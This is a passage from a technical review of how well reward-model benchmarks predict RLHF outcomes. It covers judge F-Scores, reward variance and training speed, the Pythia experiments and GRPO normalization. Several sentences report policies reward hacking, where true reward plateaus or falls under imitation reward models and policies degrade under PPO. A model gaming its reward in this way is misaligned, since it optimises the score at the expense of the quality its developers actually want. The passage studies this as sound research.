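On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Their F-Scores were therefore 30.6% and 44.5%, despite nearly equal accuracy.

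Lai and colleagues judge whether reasons are right by comparing them with reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references by combining the comments of several human annotators. The other two benchmarks record only a winner, so Gemini was given the correct verdict and wrote a justification. Gemini also checked whether each judge's reasons matched the reference. On 53 examples, its checks agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 means perfect agreement). F-Score still partly measures how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's, and a judge with a different but valid reason can lose points.

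Lai and colleagues correlated these measures with the average performance of the trained policies on eight tests.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy | F-Score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The paper doesn't state how many judges these figures cover, but they appear to cover seven, the six Qwen3-based judges whose results it lists and RRM-32B. A count of seven reproduces the published correlations if the policy trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8 points, compared with 53.9 for the untrained policy.

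Most of the contrast between the two measures comes from RRM-32B. Without it, label accuracy correlates with policy performance at 0.65 to 0.81, and F-Score at 0.81 to 0.92. F-Score still correlates more strongly, but with six judges the difference could easily be chance. RRM-32B also differs from the other six in lineage as well as reasoning. They are Qwen3 models, like the policy, and this difference could have contributed to RRM-32B's bad result.

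Lai and colleagues also ran a more direct test by training judges to give better reasons. They rewarded one version for every correct verdict and the other only when its reasons were correct too. Policies trained with the second version scored higher, at 59.7 compared with 57.6 for 8-billion-parameter judges and 61.7 compared with 59.4 for 14-billion-parameter ones. Training on verdicts alone raised the larger judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge scored 59.4, about the same as the 59.1 with the original judge, so a lower F-Score didn't hurt in that case. The judges trained on reasons also learned from Gemini's explanations, which the others never saw, so some of their advantage may come from that.

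The policy receives a reward of 1 if the judge prefers its answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise, but never the judge's reasons. So if F-Score predicts the outcome, it must be because judges that give bad reasons on benchmark pairs also tend to give bad verdicts on the new answers that training produces. Measuring the judges' accuracy on those answers would test this directly. F-Score can't be computed for ordinary reward models, because they give no reasons.

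### How strong the evidence is

The number of reward models in a comparison limits the evidence more than the number of prompts or votes. For example, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models recognize what a particular user wants. The paper compared six reward models' accuracy on this benchmark with the performance of a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, as judged by a language model. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues argue that the ranking is robust because each reward model's accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per topic. Those pairs make each accuracy precise, but the correlation still rests on only six models, and a random ranking of six would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four.

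The table lists each measure and the use it was tested on. The correlations come from different policies, tests and judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Measure | Use | Correlation with the result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench responses | Best-of-n sampling | 0.75 | Wen and colleagues: 10 reward models, another reward model as gold |
| Accuracy on RewardBench responses | PPO without a KL penalty | 0.64 | The same 10 |
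| Expected calibration error | Best-of-n sampling; PPO without a KL penalty | 0.17; 0.06 | The same 10 |
| Accuracy on human votes | DPO on fixed responses | 0.77, or 0.80 using the weaker categories | Frick and colleagues: 9 reward models, 12,190 human votes |
| Agreement with the human ranking of language models | DPO on fixed responses | About 0 | The same 9 |
| RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 sampling | 0.87 | Malik and colleagues: 113 reward models, seven tests |
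| RewardBench 2 score | PPO | 0.72, but −0.72 without three deliberately bad models | Malik and colleagues: 17 reward models, nine tests |
| Accuracy adjusted for harm | RLHF | Usually higher than for plain accuracy, sometimes still weak | Shang and colleagues: three families of language models |
| Label accuracy of generative judges | PPO | 0.22 to 0.38, or 0.65 to 0.81 without one judge | Lai and colleagues: apparently 7 judges, eight tests |
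| F-Score of generative judges | PPO | 0.92 to 0.96, or 0.81 to 0.92 without one judge | The same 7 |
| Accuracy on personal preferences | Best-of-16 sampling; PPO | 0.26; 0.37 | Ma and colleagues: 6 reward models, a language model as judge |

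## The spread of scores and the speed of learning

Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can train a policy at very different speeds, because policy gradients depend on the size of score gaps. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, so a slow reward model may leave the policy barely improved. Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton University prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Their proof is based on reward variance, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

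### Reward variance and the gradient

Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two responses drawn at random from the policy. Suppose one response scores 1 and another scores 0. If the policy writes each half the time, the reward variance is 0.25. If it writes the response that scores 0 98% of the time, the variance is about 0.02, even though the gap is the same. The prompt offset doesn't affect the variance because it cancels in every gap.

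In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analyze, the gradient for a response's logit is again

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

If the likely responses all score close to the average, the factor r(y) − average is small for each of them. A rare response may score far above the average, but then the factor π(y) is small. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of π(y)² × (r(y) − average)² over all responses. No probability exceeds 1, so this sum is at most the sum of π(y) × (r(y) − average)², which is the reward variance. The length of the gradient therefore can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores, even if the policy's average reward is far below the best possible.

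Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar limit for neural language models, in which the gradient's length is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation to the power 2/3. They also found that in three of seven text-generation datasets, the starting model's responses to many prompts all scored about equally badly, and reinforcement learning barely improved them. The optimizer Adam didn't help, because it rescales the update for a whole batch, so low-variance prompts still contribute a negligible share. Training on demonstrations first did help. On some datasets, demonstrations for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with demonstrations for all of them.

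### What the theorems prove

A small gradient at the start would matter little if it soon grew. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too. Their bound is

time ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Here, time is how long training takes to increase the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount, using either the reward model's score or the true reward. The variance is computed under the starting policy and averaged over all training prompts. C depends on the chosen increase in reward, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the network's sensitivity to changes in its parameters. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold.

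The actual slowdown can be larger. Shrinking every score gap by a factor of 32 lowers the variance about a thousandfold and makes every gradient 32 times smaller, so plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty takes 32 times as long. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, though *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse. For a simple policy gradient method without a KL penalty, the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. That improvement is in the training score, which may differ from real quality.

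A further theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The accurate one gives all responses scores within a tiny interval. The inaccurate one gives a single excellent response a score of 1 and ranks all the others wrongly, with scores close to 0. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but its mistakes hardly matter because they only affect the order of responses that it scores far below the excellent one. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models are fast and others are slow, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to be slow.

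These Princeton results all assume exact gradients and an extremely small learning rate, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. The time bound covers any language model that turns logits into token probabilities in the usual way, but the comparisons between reward models cover only tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every possible response to every prompt. Unlike a language model, a tabular policy can't generalize from one response to a similar one.

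### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of on-policy pairs, in which the starting policy had written both responses. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which left the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged.

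| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
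| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiments used RLOO, a policy gradient method that uses the scores of the other responses to a prompt as the baseline. They sampled two responses per prompt, so each update was proportional to the gap between the two scores. After one epoch (half a pass over the prompts in this setup), the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. Training was much slower with the compressed reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, even training on ArmoRM itself was slower than training on some of its imitations.

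The imitations lost this lead with longer training. When policies were trained on them, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

These correlations are based on six reward models, excluding ArmoRM itself. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.83 correlation is about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those five which one matters. Only the compressed model breaks this pattern, and Razin and colleagues built it to have low variance.

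The compressed model is also an odd example of a slow reward model. Its average variance is a little under half of ArmoRM's, which raises the theoretical bound by only about a third. It was slow mainly because the policy learned almost nothing from half of the prompts. Accuracy would not have revealed this, so the example supports the theorem's main point, but it is more like discarding half the training prompts than using a reward model with slightly narrow gaps between scores.

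In four variations of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, variance predicted the true gain less well.

| Setup | Variance and gain in training reward | Variance and true gain | Variance with accuracy and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as the true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
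| Pythia-1B, scores normalized differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The high correlations between the spread of scores and the gain in training reward result partly from how the gain is measured. If two policies each improve by one standard deviation of their own reward model's scores for a prompt, the policy whose reward model has the wider spread will show the larger gain.

### Normalization brings back the prompt offset

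Multiplying all scores by 10 raises reward variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so variance is meaningful only when the scores are on a common scale. For each reward model, Razin and colleagues scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts, pooled the 5,000 scores, subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation.

After this step the total variance is 1, so the average reward variance is the share of variation that lies within prompts. ArmoRM's value of 0.256 means that about three quarters of the variation in its scores lies between prompts. In a Bradley-Terry model, the between-prompt part includes the prompt offsets, which the training data don't determine. Suppose a reward model's scores have a variance of 1 within prompts and 1 between them, for a share of 0.5. Adding random prompt offsets with a variance of 2 would lower the share to 0.25. The offsets would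 also slow the start of plain gradient training, because the normalization would divide every gap by a larger number.

This may partly explain why the five imitations have higher variance than ArmoRM. Their training included the penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero, which limits how much the level of scores differs between prompts.

The last row of the table above avoids the problem by dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average within-prompt variance. Every reward model then has the same average variance during training, so the theoretical bound no longer differs between them. Variance under the original normalization still correlated with the true gain, but only at 0.28, and differences in average variance can't explain this remaining correlation.

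### The best reward model depends on the policy

Because reward variance depends on the policy's probabilities, one policy can learn quickly from a reward model while another learns slowly from it. Suppose responses A and B are equally excellent. One reward model scores A at 1 and every other response at −1, and a second scores B at 1 and every other response at −1. If a policy produces A 20% of the time and B once in a million, the reward variance is 0.64 under the first reward model and 0.000004 under the second, so the policy learns faster from the first. A policy that often produces B and almost never produces A learns faster from the second. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for tabular policies that start with the same average true reward.

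They also trained six policies with each of four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts. "Instruct" marks Llama models whose developer had already trained them as assistants, and the other policies first learned from UltraFeedback responses.

| Policy | GRM-Gemma (2B) | GRM-Llama (3B) | RM-Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
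| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smaller language models had a different best reward model, but GRM-Llama was best for all three larger ones. RM-Tulu's clear lead on Llama-3.2-1B disappeared when the researchers used GRPO instead of RLOO, while GRM-Gemma's lead over GRM-Llama on Pythia-1B grew.

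Reward variance doesn't explain which of the four reward models produced the largest true gain, and accuracy on the policy's own responses was a better guide. Depending on the policy, the correlation with true gain is between −0.56 and 0.23 for variance and between 0.28 and 0.93 for accuracy. RM-Gemma is the main reason for the difference. It had the highest variance for every policy and its own score rose the most, but it was the least accurate on the policy's responses and produced the smallest true gain for four of the six policies. Four reward models are a very small sample, but they are ordinary ones that weren't built to make a point.

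The spread of scores doesn't matter in best-of-n sampling, which ignores the size of score gaps. Sun and colleagues' argument that correct order is enough therefore holds for best-of-n sampling but not for a policy gradient run of limited length. Fang and colleagues compared three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but two of them soon made the policy worse under PPO. They attribute this to reward hacking, so it is a separate reason not to judge a reward model for policy training by its best-of-n results.

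### Noise and per-prompt standardization

Errors also spread scores. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt has a variance of 0.2 and the reward model's independent errors add 0.4. Reward variance triples to 0.6, but the added variance contains no information about quality. If a response gets the same error every time, the policy learns the error along with the quality. An error that changes with each scoring cancels out in the average update but makes individual updates less reliable. AI judges can make this second kind of error, and *ODRPO* (2026) reports that even a capable judge based on Qwen3 scores identical responses inconsistently.

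Scaling up the scores doesn't solve the problem, because it amplifies the noise in sampled gradients along with the signal. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, scaling didn't change the pattern of results. They suggest that training reward models to leave a larger margin between chosen and rejected responses might work better. But wider margins could worsen gap calibration, since a reward model that already predicts agreement correctly would become overconfident.

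GRPO standardizes scores separately for each prompt, which would almost completely undo the compression in the Pythia experiment, because scores of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 3. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which matters only when the spread is tiny.) With two responses per prompt, the advantages depend only on the sign of the gap between the two scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* notes, so all perfectly accurate reward models would produce the same updates. The slow learning with the compressed reward model therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward model.

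When good responses are rare, reward variance is low, and standardization only partly compensates. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That is 0.5 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.14 for one it solves 2% of the time. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the update is proportional to the variance, which is 0.25 for the first prompt and 0.02 for the second. The division reduces the ratio between the two prompts' updates from about 13 to 3.6.

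Standardization also gives noisy prompts more influence. Suppose errors have a variance of 0.1 on two prompts, while true quality has a variance of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Standardization gives both prompts equal weight, although true quality accounts for 91% of the variance on the first and only 9% on the second. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and tests it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a Bradley-Terry-style reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) likewise found only a small effect on school mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model.

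*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards as a way to adapt the step size to the curvature of the objective, which differs between prompts. One method in the paper also samples prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation, so training seldom uses prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

### Variance across prompts and over time

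Other work from 2026 uses reward variance to choose prompts rather than to choose reward models. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained language model agents on puzzles, navigation and mathematics. It sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured each training term's contribution to the gradient. The reward's contribution grew steadily with variance, while that of the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed flat, so the penalty and bonus dominated training on low-variance prompts. In a more direct test, the paper ranked prompts by reward variance and trained four policies, each on a different quarter. The policy trained on the highest-variance quarter did best, and performance fell with each lower quarter.

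Their filter keeps the highest-variance prompts in each round. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the best success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.6% to 74.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from a box-pushing puzzle (12.9% to 28.9%) and a navigation task (67.0% to 77.9%). The average gain was smaller with GRPO (3.7 points) and Dr. GRPO (0.8 points).

Wang, Gui and colleagues also made the moves in the navigation task increasingly random. The filter helped when up to half of the moves were random, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above, where variance mostly reflected luck. These experiments confirm that variance affects how much a policy learns from a prompt. They don't show that a developer should prefer a reward model with higher variance, because the rewards came from the tasks themselves. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks without checkable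 answers by adapting prompts so that the current policy's responses differ in reward.

Shang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the variance theorem, show why variance at the start of training can mislead. In the earlier example of a mediocre response that holds back an excellent one, the reward variance starts at 0.059 with the correct scores and 0.010 with the helpful mistake. With the correct scores, however, the variance falls as the policy shifts toward the mediocre response. It is down to 0.005 once the policy writes that response 98% of the time and the excellent one 1% of the time.

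The same thing can happen with partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, one of which it already followed much more often than the other. Giving half a point for each instruction can produce more variance at the start than giving one point only for following both. If the policy follows one instruction half the time and the other 2% of the time, independently, the variance is 0.067 with partial credit and 0.010 without it. In the experiment, the policy could end up learning only the easier instruction with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the policy started out following the two instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work.
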